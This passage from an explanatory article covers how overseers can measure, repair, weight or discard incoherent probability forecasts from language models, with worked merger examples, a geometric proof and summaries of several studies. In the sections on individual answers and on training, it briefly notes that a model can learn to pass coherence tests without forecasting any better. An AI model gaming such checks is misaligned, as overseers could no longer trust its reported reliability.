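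It is less clear which of the two answers to believe. When the gap was large, the implied forecast was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, a 2026 study of estimates about human populations, found that several frontier models broke the law of total probability, and that implied estimates, built up from small subgroups, often matched human data better than direct estimates for the whole population. The study calls this the macro fallacy. A model may have learned a lot about particular groups without combining it well, whereas Potash's task requires an inference at every step, and each step can add an error. There is no general rule, so an overseer needs some resolved questions of the relevant type to decide which answer to use.

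### Calibrated forecasts can still be incoherent

Many developers report calibration instead of coherence, but calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for other values.

Suppose a forecaster is asked, for many races between three equally strong runners, how likely it is that the first runner wins, that the second wins, and that one of those two wins. The correct probabilities are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the answer is yes to 4/9 of all the questions. A forecaster who always says 4/9 is perfectly calibrated but incoherent, because they give "the first or the second" the same probability as each of them separately.

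In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou used their test suite, CoherenceBench, to examine widely used methods for getting confidence estimates from language models. Methods that appeared well calibrated still systematically violated the rules of probability. A coherent forecaster never gives a claim less probability than a stronger claim that implies it, but in 31% of cases models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions. Common techniques that reduced calibration error left these violations unchanged. Step-by-step reasoning and training on human feedback made the estimates more useful but did not make them coherent.

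*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a companion paper by the same researchers, trained a model with a direct penalty for Dutch books. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of questions outside the training set. A good calibration record therefore can't replace a coherence test, and a developer who wants coherence probably has to train for it.

### Comparing probabilities with choices

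Overseers often ask a model for both a probability and a recommendation. The model's probabilities may be coherent with one another and still have little to do with what it recommends. Yamin and colleagues tested this in four medical settings, including heart disease and diabetes, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one session they asked the model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In another they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

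Their main test checks whether the true diagnosis helps predict the model's choice once its stated probability is known. It should not help if the stated probability captures everything about the patient's condition that affects the choice. Suppose the model gives every patient in two groups a 0.4 probability of being ill, but recommends treatment more often in the group that turns out to be ill. Its choices then depend on evidence that the stated probability leaves out. The test does not require knowing what costs and benefits the model's choices reflect.

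All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed this test. Adding the true diagnosis improved predictions of the choice by less than 1% in some combinations and by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on children's fever. Some of the improvement could reflect reasonable use of patient features other than the probability of illness. The researchers report that most of the improvements shrank when they controlled for the evidence in the prompt, but that 12 of the 16 remained statistically significant.

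A simpler test is whether a higher stated probability makes a positive diagnosis more likely relative to a negative one. It nearly always did, except for Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, where half of the comparisons went significantly in the wrong direction. For several models, choices that involved deferring followed the expected pattern less consistently, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations at all.

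The researchers also varied the stated purpose of the forecast by announcing either a squared or an absolute penalty for errors. A probability should not depend on which penalty the forecaster expects. For most models, announcing either penalty changed the answers about as much as asking again did. For Llama, it changed them by about 0.22, more than twice the variation between repeated answers. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning caused larger shifts in every model.

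Yamin and colleagues included a test of the law of total probability, and the models that did best on choices did not consistently do best on that test. An overseer who relies on a model for both forecasts and recommendations therefore has to test separately whether the recommendations fit the forecasts, and should request the two in different sessions.

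## Repairing incoherent forecasts

The usual way to repair incoherent forecasts is projection, which picks the nearest coherent forecast under some measure of distance. With straight-line distance, projection changes the merger forecasts to 0.45 and 0.55, which have a lower total Brier score than the originals whether or not the merger closes. Every incoherent forecast has a repair that lowers its total Brier score whatever happens, provided that the overseer has correctly identified the logical relations between the questions.

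### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

De Finetti found this result while looking for a definition of coherence that did not depend on an opponent. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that forecasters who have to name betting prices might adjust them in anticipation of what the other side will do. His alternative was to penalize forecasters by their total squared error. Under this definition, forecasts are incoherent if some other set of forecasts would have a lower penalty in every possible outcome. A geometric proof shows that the two definitions are equivalent.

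We can represent the forecast as a point q, with one coordinate for each event's probability. Each possible outcome is also a point, w, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that does not. The total Brier score is then the squared distance from q to w. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points. They form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its members. We write r for the member of this set nearest to q.

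Now draw the triangle with corners q, r and w. Its angle at r must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from r towards w would lead closer to q, and that step would stay inside the convex set, so r would not be the nearest point after all. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at r, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

|q − w|² ≥ |r − w|² + |q − r|².

The left side is the score of the original forecast, and |r − w|² is the score of the repaired one. The repair therefore lowers the total score by at least |q − r|², the square of the distance moved. This holds for every w, so the overseer doesn't need to know the outcome to make the repair.

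| | Original: 0.6 and 0.7 | Repaired: 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |
| A does not happen | 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |

The improvement is 0.045 in both rows because the coherent forecasts form a straight segment between the two outcomes, which makes the angle at r exactly 90 degrees.

No rival forecast can score better than a coherent one in every outcome, because a coherent forecast's probabilities all come from a single distribution and have the best expected total score under that distribution.

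The calculation is often simple. If the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to more than 1, the overseer subtracts half of the excess from each. For more than two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, the overseer divides the excess equally among them. If this would make any probability negative, the overseer sets it to zero and subtracts the rest of the excess from the others.

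Other relations spread the correction over different questions. Suppose the model gives 0.8 for the regulator's approval, 0.7 for the shareholders' approval and, in another session, only 0.2 for the merger closing, which will happen if both approve. The first two answers require at least 0.5 for the merger, so the third is 0.3 too low. The nearest coherent forecast splits this gap equally among the three answers, giving 0.7 for the regulator, 0.6 for the shareholders and 0.3 for closing. The total score falls by 0.23 if both the regulator and the shareholders refuse, and by 0.03 in each of the other three cases.

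This repair changed the approval probability even though the mistake may lie entirely in the probability of closing. An overseer with good independent evidence about the regulator can give the approval question more weight in the distance, so that its probability moves less. The guarantee then applies to the total score computed with the same weights.

### Logarithmic and proportional repairs

The best repair depends on the score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best repair gives A a probability of about 0.445, which is the price that maximised the trader's guaranteed profit in the market-maker measure of incoherence. This repair lowers the total logarithmic score by 0.095 in either outcome, the same amount as that profit.

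Straight-line projection averages the two probabilities that the answers imply for A, 0.6 and 0.3, while the logarithmic repair averages their log-odds. The results are close here but can differ a lot near 0 and 1. If a model gives an event 0.89 and its negation 0.01, projection puts the negation at 0.06 and the logarithmic repair at 0.034.

Schervish and colleagues credit Predd and colleagues with the general result, which covers every continuous strictly proper score. Each such score defines a Bregman divergence, the expected loss in score from stating one probability when another is correct. The coherent forecast nearest to the incoherent one by this divergence scores better in every outcome. The result can fail for scores that jump at some probability, and Schervish and colleagues give an example in which no coherent forecast dominates a particular incoherent one.

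Many people instead divide each probability by the total, which gives 0.46 and 0.54 for the merger. Dividing is the exact repair for a less familiar strictly proper score, which for a forecast probability q equals q if the event does not happen and q − log q if it does. Dividing is not guaranteed to improve the Brier score. If the forecasts are 0.99 for an event and 0.02 for its not happening, dividing gives roughly 0.98 and 0.02, and the total Brier score rises from 0.0005 to 0.0008 if the event happens.

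The choice between subtracting and dividing matters more when there are more forecasts and their sum is well above 1. For example, forecasts of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 2.5. Subtracting the same amount from each gives 0.525, 0.225, 0.125 and 0.125, whereas dividing each by the total gives 0.36, 0.24, 0.2 and 0.2. Only subtraction makes the leading outcome more likely than the other three combined.

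For the merger, any coherent forecast that puts A between about 0.43 and 0.474 has a better total Brier score than the original in both outcomes. All three repairs fall in this range. Dominance rules out the original forecast but doesn't establish that 0.45 is the right replacement.

### Single questions and wrong relations

The guarantee applies to the total score, so the repair may hurt an overseer who relies on the forecast for only one question. If the merger closes, the score on A worsens from 0.16 to 0.3025. The total still improves because the score on not-A falls from 0.49 to 0.3025.

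Any repair that changes the probability of an event whose outcome is open can make the forecast's score worse. Lowering the probability worsens the score if the event happens, and raising it worsens the score if it doesn't. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves a version of this for whole streams of forecasts. Without outcome data, no rule that changes the answers to such a question can guarantee that their expected Brier score will not get worse.

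Repair can also damage calibration. In an example adapted from Kato, half of all mergers close, and a model gives a probability of closing of 1 to those that do and 0 to those that don't. It also gives every merger a 0.5 probability of failing. Each set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, but together they are incoherent. Projection changes the probabilities of closing to 0.75 and 0.25. The total Brier score for each merger falls from 0.25 to 0.125, as the theorem requires, because the forecasts of failure improve by more than the forecasts of closing worsen. But events given a probability of 0.75 now always happen and those given 0.25 never do, so neither set of forecasts is still calibrated.

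Even the guarantee for the total score no longer holds if the overseer mistakes how the events are logically related. In the earlier example, the AI coherently gave a probability of 0.3 that the merger will close this year and 0.2 that the companies will call it off this year. An overseer who mistook these events for complements would "repair" the forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45. If the merger is still pending at the end of the year, this raises the total Brier score from 0.13 to 0.505. The first step of the proof fails because the actual outcome lies outside the set onto which the overseer projected.

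### Forecasts assembled from several components

Many AI systems split a task among components that each receive only part of the information. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied the forecasts that such systems assemble. In one example, four components each estimated the probability that the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. The sectors were infrastructure, model laboratories, applications and everything else. No component had the information that these four sectors covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 2.50.

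Kotawala's main experiment used 469 sets of related questions, 402 from the benchmark of Paleka and colleagues and the rest from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered each question eight times. Kotawala made each model's averages coherent by projection, then picked a model at random to supply each answer in a set. Doing this four times per set produced 1,876 groups of forecasts. Because each model's forecasts were coherent before they were mixed, any incoherence in a group came from combining models.

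The combined forecasts were incoherent in 94% of the groups that listed mutually exclusive outcomes, 66% of the negations, 43% of the "or" questions and 33% of the "and" questions. Using different models explains only part of this. In a smaller test, Kotawala replaced the four different models with separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 22% and 60% of the average violation remained, depending on the logical relation. With four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average distance from coherence on the Polymarket questions fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the groups were still incoherent.

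The repair algorithm projects the combined forecast onto one group of constraints at a time. It moves to the nearest point that satisfies the first component's constraints, does the same for each of the other components and then for the relations that link them, and repeats the cycle. Simple cycling would reach a coherent forecast, but not always the nearest one. The algorithm, which Boyle and Dykstra published in 1986, therefore stores the correction it made for each group and subtracts it before projecting onto that group again. The results converge to the nearest coherent forecast. Negations and lists of exclusive outcomes need only one step.

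On the 1,770 groups with usable outcomes, repair lowered the average Brier score by 0.018. Kotawala also simulated a bettor who divides a fixed stake among the events in proportion to their probabilities, and scored the bettor by the logarithm of the share placed on the event that occurred. Repair raised this score by an average of 0.115 nats (units of natural logarithm), which corresponds to about 12% more money on that event. Nearly all of the benefit came from the least coherent groups.

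| Straight-line distance from coherence, by quarter of the groups | Reduction in Brier score | Gain for the bettor, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.004 to 0.154 | 0.012 | 0.123 |
| 0.154 to 0.545 | 0.054 | 0.221 |

The theorem implies this pattern for the Brier score, because the reduction grows with the square of the distance. It doesn't imply the same pattern for the bettor's gain, so that column is more informative. The merger forecasts, at a distance of 0.21, would be in the last row. Kotawala suggests intervening only above a threshold distance. A threshold of 0.15 flagged a quarter of the bets, including 91% of those in which incoherence cost the bettor most.

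However, the gain nearly disappeared when the bettors made the forecasts coherent themselves before deciding their stakes. On the 1,252 bets with a single winner, it fell from 0.168 to 0.006 nats per bet, and the confidence interval for the smaller gain included zero. The 0.115 average is lower than 0.168 because it counts the 518 bets without a single winner as zero. An overseer whose planning software already makes probabilities coherent should therefore expect little extra benefit from a separate repair.

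Repair also failed to improve forecasts on the "or" questions, where the average Brier score rose by 0.0027 (p = 0.07). Kotawala attributes the increase to a few sets whose recorded outcomes violated the assumed relation, as in the pending merger example.

Giving the components more information to make them agree worked less well than projection. On 30 lists of exclusive outcomes, adding web search results slightly increased the average distance from coherence, from 0.260 to 0.283, while telling each component about the other outcomes reduced it to 0.066. On a larger set of 100 lists, asking another language model to reconcile the answers reduced the distance from 0.214 to 0.028 but made seven lists worse. Projection removed the incoherence completely in about a millisecond per list. It had an advantage in this comparison, because the algorithm received the logical relations explicitly while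 the models had to work them out from text. In practice, somebody has to supply those relations, which may be the hardest part of the job when the chain of questions is loosely written.

### Evidence on individual answers

Paleka and colleagues tested whether repair improves the answer to the question a user asked. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes logically related ones and puts them all to a base model, GPT-4o mini. It then applies the logarithmic repair and returns only the repaired answer to the original question. It can apply the same procedure to its own output up to four times.

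This does not guarantee coherent answers. Suppose the base model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question. When asked about the first wording, the system compares it with the second and returns about 0.55. When asked about the second, it compares that with the third and returns about 0.65, so its answers still differ. But repeated repair did reduce violations of the checks the system used, most of all for negation.

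The improvement did not reliably extend to other checks or to accuracy. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the accuracy test scored only the original questions, not the related ones the system wrote. Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model could learn to do well on consistency without becoming a better forecaster.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (September 2026) projected a small model's answers to 206 pairs of factual statements onto the nearest coherent ones, with mixed results. On pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs that expressed the same statement in different ways, it fell by 3.3 points, from 50.0% to 46.8%. Accuracy can fall even when squared error improves. If a true statement gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.2 in the other, averaging gives 0.375 for both, which lowers the total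 squared error but puts both answers below 0.5, so neither counts as correct.

The difference between negation pairs and paraphrase pairs may come from a general tendency to agree. This tendency raises the probabilities of both a statement and its negation, and repair cancels the two errors. It also raises both probabilities in a paraphrase pair, but averaging them leaves the bias in place. If this explanation is right, repair helps most when related questions push the model's errors about a statement in opposite directions.

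One method that did improve individual answers relies on a bias of this kind. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) observe that a model may give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. When a model has little information about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt seems to raise its confidence in that claim. Their method, DINCO, has the model write alternative answers and state its confidence in each separately. It then divides the confidence in the main answer by the total for all the answers, unless that total is below 100%. If the two birth years were the only candidates, each would end up at 50%. DINCO averages the adjusted confidence with the share of answers that agree with the main one when the model is asked the question repeatedly.

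On 1,000 trivia questions, dividing by the total reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171, and the full method reduced it to 0.097. The Brier score fell from 0.242 to 0.190 and then to 0.155. For GPT-4.1 on a harder set of questions, the full method reduced the calibration error from 0.547 to 0.089. These gains depend on the assumption that the model inflates its confidence in all the competing answers by about the same factor, and the dominance theorem doesn't guarantee them. The assumption apparently held well enough for short factual questions, but forecasters would need to check it against some resolved cases before relying on it for mergers.

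DINCO also shows that assuming the wrong relation between answers can make calibration worse than leaving the forecasts unrepaired. The alternative answers often overlap, as "the UK" and "Britain" do, so the method uses a separate language model to detect overlapping answers and reduce their weight. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed this step and treated all the answers as mutually exclusive, dividing by the total produced a calibration error of 0.358, compared with 0.240 without any repair.

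### Training for coherence

Incoherent forecasts have to be repaired again for every new set of questions. A developer can instead try to train a model to give coherent answers in the first place. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the largest guaranteed Dutch-book profit as a training penalty. Because calculating this profit doesn't require knowing the outcomes, a developer can generate as many training questions as needed. The paper stresses that a model that incurs no penalty could still have terrible probabilities, and that the penalty should supplement other training signals.

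Ordinary training may not make forecasts coherent by itself. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes a model trained on texts from two equally large groups of writers, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. The groups favour different styles, so 65% of the texts in the first style assert the claim, compared with 35% in the second. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.65 when a question is written in the first style and 0.35 when it is written in the second. A user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true, so these probabilities are incoherent, and a bettor can buy at 0.35 and sell at 0.65 for a certain profit of 0.3. More data would not remove the difference, because the model already predicts the texts correctly.

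The study then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with a penalty for the profits a bettor could make from its incoherence. The penalty covered statements paired with their negations, and the same statement in two question formats. In the first experiment, incoherence on negations almost vanished, but two of the four runs became more coherent by losing accuracy. The study found that this can happen either when every probability moves to 0.5 or when the answers become extreme and mutually consistent but have little to do with the truth.

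A second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met the study's criterion for stability, and average accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on the facts alone. Another experiment kept the Brier penalty but removed the betting penalty, to find out which penalty was responsible for these results.

| Training | Typical violation on negations | Average profit from two question formats |
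|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Both columns use the largest-deviation measure, which gives the merger forecasts a score of 0.15. The Brier penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement across question formats, which required the betting penalty.

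The gains carried over only partly to other models and phrasings. The training also improved coherence without reducing accuracy in a second small model, Phi-3.5 mini, and most of the effect remained when negations were phrased in a new way. With the same training settings, a larger model of 7 billion parameters fell to 51% accuracy on facts in one of four runs. This did not happen in four exploratory runs with other training settings. The tests used short templates with known answers, so they do not show that the method would work on forecasts about open questions.

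Training can also improve coherence without a specific penalty for incoherence. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced its coherence violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. This method has the advantage of rewarding accuracy directly, but it requires resolved questions.

Projection is the practical option for most overseers, who can't retrain the models they use. It takes little compute, and they can undo it. Training can affect questions nobody thought to check, but it also makes later coherence tests less informative, because a model can learn to pass them without learning anything about the world. In the same study, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measured incoherence within a single question format, partly because it was overconfident and gave answers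 close to 0 or 1 on nearly every kind of statement.

### The information that repair removes

A repaired forecast looks exactly like one that never needed repair. For an event and its negation, projection preserves the difference between the two probabilities but discards their sum, which shows whether they were coherent. The pairs 0.1 and 0.2, 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.85 and 0.95 all become 0.45 and 0.55, although only the second pair was coherent.

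Later checks cannot recover this information. Kato points out that a projected forecast passes every test that uses only the answers and their logical relations, even if its calibration is worse than before. Kotawala warns that repaired forecasts may be confidently wrong on the inputs where the components disagreed most, and recommends reporting the distance from coherence alongside the usual measures of calibration.

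For the merger, this means passing on the original answers of 0.6 and 0.7 along with the repaired 0.45. A planner who sees only the 0.45 has no reason to treat it differently from a forecast on which every session agreed, and may sign a contract that is profitable at 0.45 but loses money at 0.3. With the original answers, the planner can check whether the decision would change anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 and, if so, ask for better evidence.

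## Discarding or down-weighting incoherent forecasts

Repair assumes that incoherent answers contain information worth keeping. Sometimes they contain very little, and the overseer does better to ignore them.

The model may have misunderstood a question. For example, it may have given the 0.7 for the merger failing in a session where it confused the merger with an earlier deal between the same companies. Projection would then average answers about two different deals, and the resulting 0.45 would not be a forecast for either.

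The model may also have no stable opinion to recover. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) discusses probes, small classifiers that estimate a model's probability for a claim from its internal activations. Hess and Levine suggest that if the estimates for related claims are far from coherent, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed the relevant activations. An overseer's questions can also miss an opinion the model does have, so a contradiction is only some evidence that it has none.

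### One answer, one group of questions or a whole model

To discard a single answer, the overseer needs a way to tell which one is wrong. An answer whose explanation describes the wrong deal can be discarded, but a general rule such as "trust the direct answer" is much less reliable. When direct and implied forecasts conflicted badly in Potash's test, the implied one was closer to the truth in 38% of cases for DeepSeek V4-Pro and in 50%, the same as chance, for both Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3.

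Discarding the whole group of related answers avoids this choice. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25 of Potash's 130 tests had a gap of more than 0.5 in log-odds, and leaving them out lowers the average error of its direct forecasts from 0.73 to about 0.50. For Claude Haiku 5.5, leaving out 32 tests lowers the error from 0.50 to about 0.37. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps that large, so leaving them out changes almost nothing. But the overseer still needs a forecast for the discarded questions, and those may be hard for any forecaster.

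Dropping a whole model makes sense only if its incoherence is widespread. DeepSeek's median gap was 0.013, and most of its incoherence came from a few questions. On the 91 tests with a gap of 0.1 or less, its average error was 0.29, not much worse than the 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5. An overseer who dropped DeepSeek for its failures would lose those forecasts too. A model that contradicts itself on most questions is a better candidate for replacement, since the more incoherent models in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison were generally less accurate.

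### Weighting forecasters by coherence

With several forecasters, the overseer can reduce the influence of the incoherent ones without excluding them. In coherence weighting, a forecaster counts for less the further its answers lie from coherence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, use the weight

w = e^(−βd),

where d is the straight-line distance from the forecaster's answers to the nearest coherent ones, and β sets how severely the formula penalises incoherence. If β is zero, everyone counts equally. The overseer repairs each forecaster's answers by projection, then takes the weighted average.

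Suppose three models forecast the merger and β is 5.

| | A | Not-A | A after repair | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Third model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

The combined probability of A is

(0.35 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.30) / (0.35 + 0.70 + 1) ≈ 0.45,

compared with 0.47 for a plain average. Raising β to 10 gives 0.42, and raising it to 100 gives 0.30, which is the third model's forecast alone. The choice of β therefore matters a lot, and there is no agreed way to make it.

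In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues compared this exponential formula with two others. One weights forecasters by their rank, so that the second most coherent gets half the weight of the first. The other scales the weights so that the least coherent forecaster always gets zero, so if there are only two forecasters, it ignores one of them. They preferred the exponential formula because it behaved most predictably.

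Averaging forecasts without repairing them can give an incoherent result. In an example from *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, one of three judges gives 0.6 to "p and q" but 0 to q, and the plain average of the three is also incoherent. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes repairing before averaging, averaging before repairing, and doing both in one step by finding the coherent forecast with the smallest weighted distance from all the judges' forecasts. With squared distance, all three methods give the same merged forecast.

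### Experiments with human forecasters

Predd and colleagues, in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), developed a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves and answer only some of the questions. They adjusted all the forecasts together to make them coherent, without favouring the more coherent experts, and reported gains over rival methods on real forecasting data. Wang and colleagues, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), also weighted each person's forecasts by their likely credibility. The weighted method was significantly more accurate than joint adjustment alone on nearly half a million estimates, from about 16,000 people, about events related to the 2008 US presidential election.

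A smaller experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), helps explain why weighting can work. On each of 60 topics, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Repair and weighting together improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

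Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to separate the effect of weighting from that of repair. They simulated 1,000 groups of each size up to 100, repaired every answer, and compared weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error by up to 21.4%, and it helped more when related questions were far apart than when they were consecutive. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without remembering the earlier ones, but a student who is guessing probably won't unless the questions are close enough together to make the numbers add up. For a language model, asking related questions in fresh sessions probably serves the same purpose as spacing them. Weights based on answers from a single chat would be much less informative.

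When Collins and colleagues weighted each student's forecasts on one topic by the student's coherence on the other 59, the gains in accuracy were small and inconsistent. Coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on another, so an overseer should calculate weights from questions related to the forecast rather than from a general coherence score for the model.

They also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics supplied in the task. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0% in these experiments. This figure and the 21.4% are the best results from many combinations of formula, β and group size, so a typical gain would be smaller.

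Mandel and colleagues found no benefit from weighting. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. The four probabilities summed to an average of 1.77 among analysts using a standard analytic technique and 1.54 among the others. Repair reduced the average error by 35%, and repair followed by a plain average of all 50 analysts reduced it by 61%. Weighting with β at 5 did slightly worse than the plain average.

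The researchers suggest that weighting added little after repair because the task supplied all the relevant information, leaving no hidden expertise to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, since the turtle experiments also supplied all the relevant information. But the turtle coherence test compared people's answers with the supplied statistics, which determined the correct answers, while the analysts' probabilities only had to sum to 1, which someone could manage while ignoring all the evidence. This suggests basing weights on tests that involve the evidence, such as conditional questions, instead of simple sums.

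It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Potash found a link between gaps and errors, which suggests that weighting could work, but did not test it.

### Coherent forecasters who are wrong or noncommittal

A forecaster that assigns probability 1 to one outcome and 0 to all others is coherent and gets full weight. If the third model in the merger example had given probabilities of 1 and 0, the plain average would be 0.70 and the weighted average 0.79. With β at 100, the combined forecast would be almost 1, and a planner would treat the merger as certain because of one model's forecast.

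Collins and colleagues saw this effect among the students. Severe weighting favoured students who were both coherent and certain. These students were usually right, so the average error fell, but when they were wrong, the combined forecast was badly wrong.

Coherence weighting can also favor noncommittal forecasters. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to everything and happened to count as coherent. Larger simulated groups were more likely to include one of them, so under the most severe weighting, accuracy fell as groups grew from 25 to 100. The negation test misses such people, so Karvetski and colleagues instead checked whether the probabilities of two mutually exclusive statements, A and B, added up to the probability of "A or B". Someone who answers 0.5 to all three fails this test. In Mandel and colleagues' task, an analyst who answered 0.5 for each of the four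 tribes would be 0.5 away from coherence and get a weight of only 0.08.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found a similar problem in small language models. On 204 logic problems, they asked the models whether a statement followed from the premises and, separately, whether its negation did. Sometimes neither follows, so the two probabilities may sum to less than 1, and only an excess over 1 counts as a violation. Of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B had the smallest average violation, 0.025, but it gave a definite answer to only 7.4% of the problems. A forecasting model can likewise pass the test by giving 0.05 to the merger closing this year and 0.05 to the companies calling it off, because the merger may still be pending. Mohammad and Hasan therefore recommend reporting a model's violations together with how often it commits to an answer.

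Rewarding commitment has its own cost. Hess and Levine describe a method for training probes that adds a penalty for indecision to the penalty for incoherence. With probabilities a and b for a claim and its negation, the total is

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 to a statement and its negation get a penalty of 0.25, even though 0.5 is the right answer for a fair coin. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, and a dogmatist who answers 1 and 0 gets none. No score based only on the answers can distinguish justified confidence from dogmatism, so an overseer who uses coherence weights should also check those weights against resolved questions.

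Strict exclusion also discards information that repair would keep. The typical analyst in the tribe experiment was far from coherent, so a rule against incoherent answers would probably have left few analysts to average. Once repaired, the analysts' answers still produced a combined forecast with less than half the original error.

### Keeping the reasoning and discarding the number

A model's explanation may be more useful than its probability. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 that contradicted the agent's own analysis. One question asked whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many ballots as primaries, which implies 1.34 million. It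 then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

The agent's worry about the ratio was reasonable, since a ratio below about 1.18 would have put turnout under the threshold. But an unstable ratio could make turnout either higher or lower than estimated, so an estimate slightly above the threshold supports a probability somewhat above a half, unless there is a specific reason to expect low turnout. An overseer could have kept the two figures, checked them and made a new forecast.

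In another case, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution, with the United States sponsoring a text that endorsed its own peace plan, but gave this an 8% chance. The Council adopted such a resolution on 17 November. But the agent's reasoning was not always better than its probabilities. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%. Keeping its analysis would have preserved the mistake, because it spent seven paragraphs on the case for a fall and one bullet point on the election result that prevented it.

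These cases provide little evidence of how often the reasoning is better. Expert forecasters found them by auditing 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and FutureSearch then searched for more examples of the same kind. The audit therefore left out forecasts where the agent rightly distrusted a calculation and scored well.

Before relying on an explanation, the overseer can check whether it is stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a method that samples 20 answers to a question and has another language model sort them into groups of mutually compatible answers. It then calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all 20 answers are in one group, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two groups, and about 3.0 if each answer is in its own group. Stable reasoning can still be wrong, and the sorting model can make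 mistakes, for example by grouping the same answers differently when their order changes.

### When discarding is better than repair

Discarding an incoherent forecast helps only if its replacement is more accurate than the repaired forecast. An overseer can test this on resolved questions whose forecasts failed the coherence test, by comparing the Brier scores of the repaired forecasts with those of the replacements, such as base rates. If the replacements score better, the overseer should discard similar forecasts in future.

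Without resolved questions to check the model's accuracy, the case for discarding a forecast is strongest when the explanation shows that the model misread the question, or when both its answers and its explanations keep changing with the wording. The overseer also loses less by discarding the forecast if a good independent one is available.

If the 0.7 came from a session about the wrong merger, the overseer should discard it and keep the 0.6. But if both sessions were about the right merger, and repeating them returns the same two numbers with sensible explanations, nothing identifies either answer as the mistake. Discarding both would leave only a base rate for mergers and lose anything the model had found out about this one, so it is better to repair the answers or keep the range from 0.3 to 0.6.

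## Turning incoherent forecasts into a credal set

An overseer who keeps the range from 0.3 to 0.6 treats the model's answers as limits on a probability instead of estimates of it. Several methods give this range for the merger, but another reasonable method gives the single number 0.45, and with more than two outcomes their results differ widely. It is also unclear whether any of these ranges describes what the model's information supports.

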